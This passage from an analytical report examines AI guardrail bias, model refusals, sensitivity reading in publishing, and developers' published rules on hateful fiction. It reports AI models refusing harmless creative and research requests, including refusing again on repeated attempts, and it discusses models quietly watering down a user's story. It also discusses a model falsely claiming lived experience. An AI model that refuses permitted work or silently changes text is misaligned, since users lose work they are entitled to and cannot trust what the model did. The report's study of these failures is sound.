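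The study provides much less evidence about identity. Mahomed and colleagues compared episodes that viewers had tagged with words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "blind person", but there were too few of each to reach a conclusion. Episodes tagged as involving physical disability or mental illness did score very high for violence. This could be because the program associates disability with violence, or because television shows portray them together. Films show characters with a mental health condition as violent so often that even a perfectly accurate violence detector would flag many of their stories.

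A later study by some of the same researchers, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It tested five moderation systems and found that they wrongly flagged text about identity more often than other text. The reasons followed stereotypes, as the systems were more likely to flag text about disability as relating to self-harm or health, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful. A harmless scene in which the baker counts out his pills could plausibly cause the same mistake.

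Stranisci and colleagues audited three guardrails, one each from Meta, the Chinese company Alibaba, and an academic research project. The table shows the percentage of sentences each one flagged.

| People mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
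| Non-binary people | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Western Europeans | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central Americans | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men. The results for non-binary people are mixed, since two guardrails flagged them less often than men. Qwen3Guard's figures are high partly because Stranisci and colleagues counted its middle category, "controversial", as unsafe.

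The figures for Central Americans are too extreme to take at face value. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of the same sentences, which suggests that many of those sentences came from one narrow source, such as sexual advertisements. The audit doesn't show that a guardrail would flag a story about a Guatemalan schoolteacher.

The guardrails also agreed to some extent with the list of sexual words. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

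*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*,

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. A guardrail can take the whole sentence into account, so it should be able to distinguish a sex education page from pornography that uses the same words. The overlap suggests that guardrails may not always do so, although some of it must come from sentences that really are pornographic.

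Stranisci and colleagues checked whether people would have removed the same material. They had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each against the harm of deleting it. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep came from a description of a story whose most compelling characters were a young lesbian and a Black drag queen.

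These percentages don't show that nine out of ten flags are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are harder to judge than most flagged text. The two students agreed on 85 percent of sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.46). Some of their decisions are also debatable. For example, they chose to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" because deleting it would make sex workers less visible, but many developers would delete it. The percentages also combine all groups, so they can't show whether flags on text about transgender people were wrong more often than other flags.

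Two other studies give clearer examples of mistakes on sentences like those Ruth might say. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three language models flagged a first-person remark that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested the guardrail Llama Guard 3 on slurs that members of a group use about themselves without hostility. For two of the three slurs studied, it flagged such uses at high rates and classed them as hate, as it did insults. If Ruth told the story about her brother and then cheerfully called herself a dyke, a guardrail like this could treat her no differently from him.

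### Whether refusals have fallen

Llama 2 was unusually cautious, and later models refuse much less in the tests closest to this question. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) told 16 models to adopt the personas of various kinds of people, then gave them harmless classification tasks. When asked to judge whether texts were offensive, Llama 2 13B wrongly refused 87 percent of the time and Llama 3 8B 23 percent, while later models in the Llama 3 series and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models almost never did. But not all newer models had rates this low, and Google's Gemma 2 9B still refused 13 percent of the time.

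Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the systems they tested, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all subjects. They also detected unannounced changes. In September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began to refuse some text about abortion medication.

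Neither study tested fiction, but StereoTales provides some indirect evidence, because its models produced nearly all of the 654,120 planned stories. Either the models rarely refused or the researchers repeated requests until they got a story. At Llama 2's refusal rate, more than half of the stories would have been missing after one attempt. Models now probably refuse far fewer story requests just for naming an identity.

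Refusals based on a story's subject have been more persistent. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44 percent of requests on average, mostly because they treated the survivors' experiences as too graphic. A slur against Black people almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers did not use it as an insult. A short story in the voice of one of these survivors would contain the same words and events.

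The most recent test of creative work, *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), covers interactive stories and games. In it, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because its safeguards classified them as dangerous cybersecurity requests, and it refused them again on several further attempts. Elsewhere in the benchmark, some refused requests succeeded when Koenitz and colleagues repeated them or explained that the content was fictional.

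Four misclassified prompts have nothing to do with stigma, and one refused request for a map of a psychiatric hospital is weak evidence of how models treat mental illness. The map could have been for a clichéd game, since games often fill psychiatric hospitals with dangerous patients. But it could just as well have been for a game in which the player is a patient locked up for no good reason, and a refusal rules out both games.

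Users also describe refusals that seem arbitrary. A journalist for Android Authority reported that Claude Sonnet 5 objected to a creative scenario, then wrote it without comment when given the same prompts in a new conversation. New grounds for refusal can also appear quickly. The Next Web (2026) reported that ChatGPT began declining to imitate named authors in July 2026. A single test of a model is therefore weak evidence of what a writer will get from it a few months later.

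### The case for filters

GPT-SW3, the model that Devinney and colleagues tested in Swedish, lacked Llama 2's safety training, and its training text included Flashback, a Swedish discussion forum with many slurs and much hate speech. When asked about non-binary people, it once generated a refusal to write about them "since they are not real".

Devinney and colleagues also had GPT-SW3 write 900 texts each about Black, white and Arab characters. Some contained slurs, including a dozen with a slur against Black people. In every case another character used the slur against the protagonist, as Ruth's brother does, so these texts may have portrayed racism rather than endorsed it.

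Devinney and colleagues compared violent stories in which the two people involved were not explicitly of the same race. The main character was the attacker in 86 percent of those about Black characters, 69 percent of those about Arab characters and 65 percent of those about white characters. When a white character was involved in violence, the opponent was explicitly Black 64 percent of the time.

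GPT-SW3 and Llama 2 differ in language, size and training text, so the comparison can't show how much the safety training contributed. It does support the basic argument for filtering, which is that models learn to portray people from their training text, and abusive forum posts are a poor source for portraying the people they target. A user who asks for a story about a Black teenager and gets racist abuse also doesn't get the story they wanted.

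Guardrails are better suited to stopping slurs than patterns like this one, which are visible only across multiple stories. They also miss polite prejudice, such as the hiring managers' remarks about disabled candidates.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found both kinds of error. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and texts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed coded hate speech, especially against LGBTQ people. A stricter service would remove more passages like Ruth's, while a more lenient one would let through more abuse of people like her, so reducing both errors would require a service that used context better.

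Protection from hate speech also varies between services. An article from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication reports that seven moderation systems agreed more about hate speech concerning race, gender and sexual orientation than about hate speech concerning education or class. One system might therefore block an insult to a poor character that another allows.

The right balance depends on who will read the story. One of the comedians wanted performers to be able to set their own filters, which makes sense for an adult writing for other adults. A bedtime-story app could reasonably leave out what Ruth's brother called her, but a novelist may need the word to explain why Ruth hasn't spoken to him for thirty years.

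## Sensitivity reading and its critics

A guardrail classifies Ruth's story about her brother without information about who wrote it or what happens in the next chapter. In a slower process, a publisher or author pays a sensitivity reader to check a manuscript for inaccurate or stereotyped portrayals of a group. The reader usually belongs to that group. A lesbian reader of Ruth's age could tell the author that the insult is believable, but that the mother would have mentioned it afterwards, if only to ask Ruth not to upset her brother.

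Sensitivity reading spread during the 2010s, mainly in fiction for children and young adults. Critics call it censorship, while defenders compare it to checking facts with an expert. Which description fits a case depends largely on who can refuse a change.

### How a read works

A sensitivity reader's client is typically an author writing about another culture, according to a description that Carter (2019) quotes in *BPC Bulletin*, a digest of commentary on free expression. Publishers also hire readers directly, as The Conversation's *In the far from diverse publishing industry, sensitivity readers are vital* explains. Either way, the reader normally sees the book while it is still a draft.

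Authors at first found readers informally. The website Writing in the Margins then began listing readers with their areas of expertise, according to MPR News' *The debate over authors' use of sensitivity readers* (2017). Many readers are also writers or editors. A public list has a drawback for the traits in this report, because someone who wants to review novels about schizophrenia has to disclose their own diagnosis publicly. Goffman distinguished visible stigmas from concealable ones, and people with a concealable stigma may have good reasons not to put it on a website.

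The reader then writes a report, which according to The Conversation usually covers omissions, inconsistencies, clichés and credibility problems. Suppose a novelist sends a manuscript about the baker to a reader who has schizophrenia. The reader might point out that the baker misses one dose on Monday and attacks a customer on Tuesday, although a relapse usually takes weeks or months to develop. The reader might also ask why nobody at the bakery notices his hands shaking, and say that the joke about his pill organizer is good and should stay. Comments like these identify a passage and explain the problem, and the author can respond in several ways.

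Sensitivity reading pays badly. One sensitivity reader, writing for the Canadian bookselling site All Lit Up, mentions a "nominal fee", and press reports from 2017 put the usual starting price at about $250 per manuscript. If reading a novel and writing the report take 20 hours, a $250 fee works out to $12.50 an hour.

Dhonielle Clayton, a Black American novelist who was reviewing five or six children's books a month in 2017, told MPR News that she had advised an author to cut a secondary plot about slavery from a young adult fantasy with black and brown characters, and the author did. If the subplot had no bearing on the fictional world, Clayton asked, "why must the institution of slavery follow black and brown bodies even into fiction?"

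Clayton's advice was conditional, because she objected to slavery as a stock background detail, much as Mitchell and Snyder objected to disability as a plot device. The author could also have met her objection by making slavery matter to the fictional world, and another sensitivity reader might have recommended that. Clayton named neither the book nor its author, so outsiders can't judge whether the cut improved it.

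### Accuracy, craft and who works in publishing

Kate Milford, who writes fantasy novels for children, told MPR News that she consults sensitivity readers as she would any other experts. For a book set on a privateer in the War of 1812, she did three years of research and still asked two experts for feedback. Her next book was about a Chinese boy adopted by a white family, so she asked several people, including adoptees, to read it. She said an inaccurate or insensitive portrayal of an adoptee would bother her more than an error about a schooner.

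The comparison works best for questions of fact. A naval historian can settle how a crew would have rigged a schooner, but an adoptee knows only their own experience of adoption. That is why it was important that Milford decided to ask several people.

Sensitivity reads can also improve the writing, because a stereotype is often a cliché. Jeanine Cummins's controversial novel about Mexican migrants, *American Dirt* (2020), is an example. *Booklash* (2023), a report by the writers' organization PEN America on campaigns against books, quotes the columnist Nesrine Malik, who thought Cummins had every right to tell the story but had told it badly, with two-dimensional characters. The comment about the baker's missed dose would also help the plot. If his relapse took two months, the novelist would have to decide what his colleagues noticed and why none of them spoke to him.

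Defenders add that a publisher's own staff may not notice such problems. The children's publisher Lee & Low Books surveyed the American publishing industry in 2019 and found that 76 percent of respondents were white and 11 percent had a disability. The share with a disability was less than half the share among American adults, though surveys that define disability differently are hard to compare. An editor with no experience of psychosis could easily accept the Tuesday attack because it resembles what happens in films.

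Clayton's reasons came partly from her childhood. In *What the Job of a Sensitivity Reader Is Really Like*, an interview with Vulture, she described being the only Black child in a class that read *Huckleberry Finn* aloud and snickered at its racial slur. In fifth grade she realized that the black and brown characters in Narnia and Middle-earth were all evil. She wanted books about magic and outer space, but the characters who looked like her were in books about slavery and civil rights. This helps explain her advice about the fantasy novel, whose subplot would have given such a child another story about slavery.

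### When advice becomes censorship

Clayton told MPR News that her job is to check whether a book could harm the people it portrays, not to censor anyone. Defenders also say that authors commission reads voluntarily and can ignore the results. Quillette's *Policing the Creative Imagination* (2019) disputes this and complains that reliable information about the practice is lacking. Adam Szetela interviewed people throughout the industry for *That Book Is Dangerous!* (2025). According to the Writer's Digest interview *Adam Szetela*, the censorship he describes includes "mandatory sensitivity reads".

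A sensitivity reader's comment in the margin isn't censorship, but a publisher can make accepting it a condition of publication. An author who has spent the advance and needs a second contract may not feel free to reject a report that the publisher paid for. The reader is only an adviser if the publisher still releases the book after the author refuses the changes. A publisher that drops the book because of that refusal has used the reader's opinion to control what the author can say, although it is still a private company declining to publish something.

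A publisher that can require an author to remove stereotypes can also require the removal of an account of prejudice. In 2023, Scholastic, a large children's publisher, offered to distribute *Love in the Library*, Maggie Tokuda-Hall's picture book about how her grandparents met in an American wartime camp for people of Japanese descent. According to PEN America, the offer depended on her cutting a paragraph and the word "racism" from the author's note. The demand came from worries about what schools would buy, not from a sensitivity read. Tokuda-Hall refused and made it public, and Scholastic apologized.

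The philosophical question is what counts as a threat to the freedom to read. E. E. Lawrence, a scholar of library ethics who has also written an article titled "Is Sensitivity Reading a Form of Censorship?", argues in *Of acquisitions and interference* that librarians usually define this freedom as the absence of deliberate interference with what people choose to read. Lawrence argues that this definition misses systemic threats that impoverish people's reading. For example, it covers a ban on a novel about schizophrenia but not a publishing industry that never buys such a novel from a writer with schizophrenia.

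This wider view helps defenders of sensitivity reading, who can argue that an unchecked draft may already reflect unfair limits on who gets to write and edit. But it doesn't settle the debate in their favor, because if freedom to read includes access to a wide range of fiction, the scenes that authors cut out of caution are also a loss.

PEN America sometimes, surprisingly, agrees with the defenders of sensitivity reading. *Booklash* mentions sensitivity readers only in passing and mainly criticizes the withdrawal of books and changes to finished ones. It accepts that long exposure to stereotypes can cause harm, but objects to treating offence as proof of harm. It also recommends that any revision follow the author's wishes, as is supposed to happen in a voluntary sensitivity read.

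### Fear of online outrage

Szetela attributes the changes in publishing mainly to social media. According to Random House's description of *That Book Is Dangerous!*, he spoke to literary agents, editors, authors, sensitivity readers and executives at the five largest American publishers. Almost all spoke anonymously. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it also makes their accounts hard to check. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk.

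Publishers Weekly's *Publishing's Culture Wars* reports that Adam Szetela agrees with activists that the industry needs to diversify, but thinks that pressure for ever more progressive books alienates the people who want to write and read them. Jan Baetens (2025), reviewing Szetela's *That Book Is Dangerous!*, similarly describes it as an account of a new left-wing censorship that began as a response to real failures of representation.

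PEN America's interviews support the claim that authors are afraid. Readers gave Maggie Stiefvater's *All the Crooked Saints* (2017) bad ratings on the book site Goodreads before she had finished writing it, because they objected to its premise. An author whose publisher canceled a novel after similar criticism told PEN America that writers are always told everything will be fine if they do their research and get sensitivity readers. The author no longer believed this and would tell anyone with a similar idea not to bother.

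PEN America also examined 16 books that authors, publishers or estates withdrew between 2021 and 2023, only four of which are still in print. Sixteen is a small number for an industry that publishes many thousands of books a year, and several of the books were withdrawn over an author's politics or alleged crimes, not over their characters. A few well-publicized cases could still make many writers cautious.

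Fear also affects how an author uses a sensitivity reader's report. Hillary Jordan, whose novel *Mudbound* has both Black and white narrators, told MPR News that sensitivity readers are fine as a source of information but troubling as a tool for managing risk. A novelist who wants to understand the baker can reject half of the comments, but fear of an online campaign is a reason to accept them all, including those that make the character duller. Ooligan Press' *On Sensitivity Readers* reports the related worry that the practice will lead to "sanitized books that tiptoe around difficult topics".

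Sensitivity reads give authors little protection from public criticism. Several Muslim sensitivity readers approved *American Heart*, Laura Moriarty's novel about a future America that imprisons Muslims, and a Muslim critic praised it in the trade magazine *Kirkus*. Online critics still attacked the book, and *Kirkus* revised the review. Current Affairs' *Bring On The Sensitivity Readers* (2018) argues that sensitivity readers had little to do with the fate of such books. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the readers for campaigns against these books, but it also means that authors who pay for a read to protect themselves from such campaigns are wasting their money.

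Amélie Wen Zhao's fantasy novel *Blood Heir* had a better outcome. Some early readers saw its enslaved population as a reference to American slavery and found the treatment insensitive. Zhao, who immigrated from China at 18, had been thinking of human trafficking in Asia. She canceled publication in January 2019, then revised the book to make that connection clearer, with help from sensitivity readers and experts on indentured servitude. The revised version came out that November and became a bestseller.

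### What one reader can miss

The Spectator's *The scourge of the sensitivity reader* (2025) objects that sensitivity readers have "no accredited expertise". It is hard to imagine what accreditation would involve, since no exam could qualify a woman to speak for all lesbians. People with the same trait disagree about how fiction should portray them. Disabled people, for example, disagree about inspiring stories.

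A simple calculation shows how easily a read can miss an objection. If a proportion *p* of a group would object to a scene, and an author consults *n* members of the group at random, then

*chance that nobody objects = (1 − p)ⁿ*.

Suppose 20 percent of a group's members would object to a scene. A single reader chosen at random from the group would have an 80 percent chance of raising no objection, and three readers would have a 51 percent chance of all passing the scene. If a thousand members then read the published book, about 200 would object. An approved book can therefore get a hostile reception even if no one was careless or dishonest. In practice, authors don't choose readers at random, and three readers from the same circle are likely to share opinions, so the real chance of missing an objection is probably higher.

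Consulting more people also turns up more objections that few in the group share. An author would need 14 readers to have a 95 percent chance of hearing the objection that 20 percent of the group shares. With that many readers, the author would also have about an even chance of hearing an objection that only 5 percent share. An author who accepted every comment would end up cutting scenes that nearly everyone in the group liked.

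Sensitivity readers can be useful without representing a whole group. A reader with schizophrenia might notice that a character's relapse happens too fast, and the author can check this with a doctor. The problem arises when an author or publisher treats one person's approval as permission from everyone else in the group.

### A substitute for hiring

Clayton herself has mixed feelings about the demand for her services. The number of children's books about characters who aren't white had risen sharply by the time she spoke to Vulture, but white authors had written most of them. A publisher could pay a Black woman a few hundred dollars to improve a white author's novel and never publish her own or offer her a job as an editor.

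According to PEN America, 78 white writers and two Latino writers reported advances of at least $100,000 in a public spreadsheet that authors compiled in 2020. Authors chose whether to contribute, so these figures don't measure the whole industry.

Refusing to use sensitivity readers wouldn't create any of the missing jobs. Even an industry with fair hiring would need outside advice, because a publisher with thirty employees can't include a former prisoner, a wheelchair user, a recovering heroin addict and someone like every other character its authors invent. But sensitivity readers have much less power than editors, because they can comment only on manuscripts that others have chosen. An editor with schizophrenia could decide to buy a novel by another person with the illness.

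### Imagining other people

The most important objection for fiction is that writers have to be free to imagine people unlike themselves. Reason's *Sensitivity Readers Are the New Literary Gatekeepers* argues that the practice "stigmatizes imagination". The novelist Zadie Smith made a subtler case in *Fascinated to Presume* (2019), an essay for The New York Review of Books. She doesn't mention sensitivity readers, but she criticizes the belief that a portrayal of a certain type of person can be absolutely correct, a belief that can underlie a bad sensitivity read.

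Smith had heard this belief from her writing students, who would tell her that a character was convincing because such a person behaves exactly this way. They said they knew this from being such a person themselves or from doing the research. Smith replies that anyone who claims a gay man would never feel something must already have a fixed caricature of gay men in mind. She adds that people rarely say "A white man would never say that!" because they assume that a white man could say almost anything. In her view, a novelist can't exactly be wrong about an invented person but can easily fail to convince readers, who each decide sentence by sentence whether to believe in the character.

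Smith takes the opposing view seriously, accepting that people may reasonably want to speak for themselves because outsiders have a long history of trapping them in false images. She remembers looking for herself in books as a girl in London and finding Mammy, the Black servant in *Gone with the Wind*. John Updike's Rabbit Angstrom did not do the same damage to white men, because readers had met so many other white male characters. Her argument is close to Mercer's about the burden of representation, and like Mercer she thinks variety would be a remedy.

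Smith's argument counts against some comments more than others. "A man with schizophrenia would never steal" is the kind of rule she objects to, and it would exclude the proud, dishonest baker discussed earlier. Her objection doesn't apply to the comment about how long a relapse takes, because that comment concerns how an illness works. A reader who writes "I don't believe he would forgive her so quickly" is only doing what Smith says every reader of a novel does, while the author can still respond.

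Demanding that writers share their characters' identities can also hurt the people the demand is meant to help. Readers criticized Veronica Roth's *Carve the Mark* as insensitive to disabled people because its heroine's magical power causes her constant pain. Roth then revealed, with evident discomfort, that she had chronic pain herself. Becky Albertalli, who wrote a popular novel about a gay teenager, came out as bisexual in 2020 after years of criticism from people who assumed she was straight. PEN America presents both as victims of a campaign for authenticity. A sensitivity read could let such writers get advice without explaining their own connection to the subject, as long as nobody asks them to prove they have one.

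### Drafts and finished books

Public arguments about sensitivity reading often rely on cases that were not about sensitivity reading. One is *A Place for Wolves*, a young adult novel by Kosoko Jackson, who had worked as a sensitivity reader for publishers. In 2018 he wrote on Twitter that Black people should write the stories about the civil rights movement, and that gay men should write the stories about boys during the AIDS epidemic. He was also among the early critics of *Blood Heir*.

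Jackson, who is Black and gay, wrote about two boys from Western countries who fall in love during the Kosovo war of the late 1990s. Critics on Goodreads objected that he had used the war as a backdrop for a romance. They also objected to an ethnic Albanian villain, because Serbian forces had killed and expelled many Kosovo Albanians during the war. In February 2019, weeks before the novel was due out, Jackson apologized and asked his publisher, Sourcebooks, to withdraw it. Sourcebooks told PEN America that the decision was his.

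Szetela calls this kind of conflict among progressives a "circular firing squad". The case is ironic, but the public campaign that stopped the book did not need a sensitivity reader's report to start. The case does weaken the idea that belonging to one marginalized group teaches a writer about others, since Jackson's experience could help him write a gay teenager but taught him nothing about being Albanian in Kosovo.

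The changes to Roald Dahl's children's books were different because Dahl had died in 1990 and millions of people already owned the originals. In February 2023 the *Telegraph* reported that his British publisher Puffin and the Roald Dahl Story Company had changed text throughout his books. PEN America counts more than 100 changes and notes that the editors also added passages of their own. They changed "fat" to "enormous" in describing Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. In *The Witches*, where bald witches hide under wigs, they added a sentence saying that women may wear wigs for many other reasons and that there is nothing wrong with this.

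The companies had reviewed the language with Inclusive Minds, an organization that works on inclusion in children's books. Inclusive Minds said that it doesn't edit texts itself. The head of Penguin Books in Britain defended the project, saying that a children's publisher has to take great care with developing minds. Publishers in the United States, France and the Netherlands declined to adopt the changes. A week after defending them, Penguin announced that it would also keep the original versions in print.

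The sentence about wigs could comfort a child who has lost her hair during cancer treatment. But the witches are still bald and wicked, an association that might upset her, and the sentence's reassuring tone doesn't suit Dahl's narrator. A sensitivity reader who had seen the draft forty years earlier could have asked Dahl why the witches needed to be bald. He might have refused to change it, or he might have invented something better. He did revise the Oompa-Loompas in 1973, after critics objected to his portrayal of them as African pygmies.

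PEN America would rather publishers explain offensive passages than alter them. Suzanne Nossel, then its chief executive, argued that such editing has no obvious limit and that people with very different values could use the same power. In its report, PEN America concedes that a few small changes to distracting references or outdated language may seem justifiable, but doubts that anyone has the authority to decide which offensive material should go.

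Even living authors can lose control of their texts. Scholastic made more than 100 edits to R. L. Stine's *Goosebumps* horror novels, including removing the word "crazy". It said it wanted to protect young readers' self-image, particularly around mental health. Stine said nobody had shown him the changes, and Scholastic later agreed to review them with him.

| Book | State of the text | Who made the decision | Result |
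|---|---|---|---|
| The fantasy novel Clayton reviewed | Draft | The author, on a reader's advice | The author removed the slavery subplot |
| *Blood Heir* | Finished but unpublished | The author, after public criticism | Publication of a revised version |
| *A Place for Wolves* | Finished but unpublished | The author, after public criticism | Withdrawal |
| *Goosebumps* | Published | The publisher, without telling the author | New wording in later editions |
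| Roald Dahl's books | Published | The publisher and the company that controls the rights | New wording, with the originals also in print |

Only the first of these cases is a straightforward sensitivity read. Someone can consistently support Clayton's work and oppose the Dahl edits, because an author can reject suggested changes to a draft, whereas Dahl's finished work was changed after he had died and could no longer object.

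### Whether reads improve books

In *Mind the Gap! The Point of Sensitivity Reading*, Groening supports the practice by citing research on how media stereotypes shape the way we treat people. The film and television experiments described earlier also suggest that portrayals affect audiences. But this evidence doesn't establish that sensitivity reads produce better portrayals.

The direct evidence comes mainly from individual books, which are a poor basis for a general conclusion. *Blood Heir* succeeded after its author consulted sensitivity readers, but she had also apologized, clarified the setting and received much publicity. *American Heart* failed to satisfy its critics after several sensitivity reads, but nobody knows how they would have reacted to the first draft. Public cases are also unrepresentative, because a mistake the reader misses may cause a scandal, while the public never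 hears about one that is caught in time, such as a character who relapses too fast.

An experiment could give a better answer. Researchers could take several dozen manuscripts about characters with a mental illness and randomly assign half of the writers a sensitivity reader and the other half an ordinary editor. The comparison needs an editor because any careful extra reading might improve a book. People with the same illness as the characters could then judge the finished versions without knowing which kind of feedback each had received, while other readers rated how much they enjoyed them. A follow-up could test whether the two sets of books differed in how they affected readers' willingness to work with someone like the main character.

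Researchers could also give the same manuscript to several sensitivity readers and measure how often they flag the same passages. If the readers mostly agreed on factual errors but not on matters of taste, authors would know which comments to take most seriously. The results could also inform the older dispute over positive images, if they showed whether sensitivity reading tends to make characters more varied or merely nicer.

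### What a model could borrow

A language model can already imitate the form of a good sensitivity reader's report. Its comments can identify a sentence, explain what seems wrong with it and suggest more than one solution, whereas a guardrail returns a category such as "hate". AI tools that comment on drafts try to do this. For Ruth's story, the model could write the slur as requested and add a note if the slur seemed to serve no purpose, instead of deleting the scene.

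A model could also leave decisions to the author. If a user asks for a thief with schizophrenia, the model could point out that the illness seems to be the only reason for the theft, suggest a motive such as the broken promise about the business, and then write whichever version the user wants. The user may have schizophrenia and know why the baker should behave badly. A model that quietly drops the illness acts more like Scholastic did with Stine, because it changes the story without showing anyone what it changed. The user is worse off than Stine, who could compare the edited text with his original.

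A model can't bring lived experience to a sensitivity read. It has processed many accounts of hearing voices, and it may be able to give more facts about medication than most people who take it. But it has never had to decide whether to tell an employer about a diagnosis, so it can't check such a scene against memory. Its comments depend on what others have written, and much of the writing about some groups comes from outsiders. If it wrote "As someone with schizophrenia, I found this hurtful", the claim to have schizophrenia would be false even if its criticism of the scene was right.

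A model also can't be accountable in the way a sensitivity reader is. Clayton has a name and a reputation, and an author can ask her to defend a comment, or can hire someone else next time. Her mistakes also have a limited reach, because she reviews only five or six manuscripts a month. A popular model could give the same mistaken advice about bakers with schizophrenia to thousands of writers in a week.

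## What developers tell their models about fiction

A language model's behavior depends partly on rules written by its developer, and several developers publish theirs. These rules show which portrayal problems the companies have tried to prevent, but not whether they succeeded. OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that its released models don't yet fully follow these guidelines.

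### Three sets of rules

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by instructions from developers (here meaning businesses that build products on the model) and then from users. Guidelines come last, and even a hint can override them. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

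The wording discussed here dates from October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 18, 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse to take part in violent or sexualized immersive role-play. The August 18, 2026 revision mainly covered teenagers' interactions with the assistant, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. Neither announcement mentions hateful content or fiction for adults, though both mention small unspecified edits.

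Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026) lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help create weapons of mass destruction. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh competing values, including creative expression, fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid. The document is undated, but Google set out such guidelines in July 2024, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot — and its users* (2024).

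| Subject | OpenAI | Askell and colleagues (Anthropic) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | Forbids it, with an exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts | Leave it to judgment | Forbids dehumanizing statements and calls for discrimination, but considers context |
| Dark themes in fiction | Allows erotica and extreme gore where an artistic context makes them appropriate | Treat refusing to engage with fiction as overcautious | Forbids gratuitous violence even in fiction, but considers artistic context |
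| Stereotypes | Does not mention them in its rules on hate or fairness | Warn in general terms against flattening human diversity | Admits that Gemini may produce "overgeneralisations" |
| Moralizing | Discourages it | Discourage it | Has no rule |
| Unrequested changes to a user's text | Forbids them by default | Warn against secretly watering down an answer | Has no rule |

The rules on hate cover some stigmatized traits more clearly than others. OpenAI's list of protected groups includes race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends with "etc.", while Google refers to legally protected characteristics. Schizophrenia would usually count as a disability, but poverty and a prison record usually are not protected. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to write a roommate ad that excludes white people but should write one that excludes parents. It should also mock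 a professor for being short and bald if he asks. A story that mocks the baker for being poor might therefore break only a default rule against gratuitous abuse, which a user can override.

### A bigoted narrator

Suppose a novelist wants a character to narrate the dinner at which he called his sister Ruth a dyke. He still thinks it was funny, and nobody in the chapter corrects him.

OpenAI has a root rule against slurs and other language that demeans a protected group. It makes an exception for depictions from "an objective point of view" that don't endorse the hatred, but the brother's point of view is not objective. Under another rule, the model should help with creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view", which is what the novelist needs. But that rule has only user-level authority, so the root rule prevails if they conflict. OpenAI lists artistic contexts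 as an exception in its rule on erotica and gore but not in its rule on hate. Taken literally, the rules give the novelist clearer permission to include gore than to include the brother's slur.

A more generous reading would let the model write the chapter, which depicts the brother's contempt without recommending it. A novelist can criticize a narrator without openly condemning him. OpenAI tells its models to consider the purpose of an instruction, to assume good intentions and never to refuse unless the rules require it. The model would still have to decide how much abuse the brother needs to utter and whether the text must show disapproval.

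Signaling disapproval would ruin many such chapters. In one of its examples, OpenAI accepts a line of antisemitic propaganda when the model labels it and explains the harm, and rejects the same line without that framing. That framing works for a history lesson, but a first-person narrator can't stop to explain that he is wrong. Huckleberry Finn uses a racial slur throughout his story and expects to go to hell for helping Jim escape from slavery. Mark Twain lets readers see that Huck's conscience is mistaken without saying so. Not every reader gets the point, and Dhonielle Clayton's classmates snickered.

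The novelist can ask for more once the chapter is written. OpenAI lets its models correct, translate or rephrase hateful text that a user supplies, as long as they add nothing hateful. A model could therefore fix the brother's grammar but might refuse to suggest a crueler insult. It also shouldn't change anything the novelist didn't ask it to change. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to label the types of data in a program that has a bug. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and point it out afterwards. By the same rule, a model that finds a problem with a sentence in the brother's chapter should keep the sentence and add a comment, much as a sensitivity reader would.

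Google's guidelines don't settle whether a model may write a chapter that exposes a bigot. They forbid suggestions that a protected group is inferior, but Google considers artistic purposes without explaining how much they count. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids users to generate content that facilitates hatred, though such a chapter arguably discourages it.

Askell and colleagues give the novelist the most support. They don't absolutely prohibit hateful language in fiction, and they count unrequested moralizing and refusals to engage with fiction as failures. They also want Claude to be open about declining any part of a request. Claude may decline to write the slur, but it shouldn't quietly make the brother merely tactless and present that as its best effort.

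### A joke about a stingy Scotsman

A second user wants a comic story about a Scottish baker who counts the raisins in every bun. The joke depends on the old stereotype that Scots are stingy.

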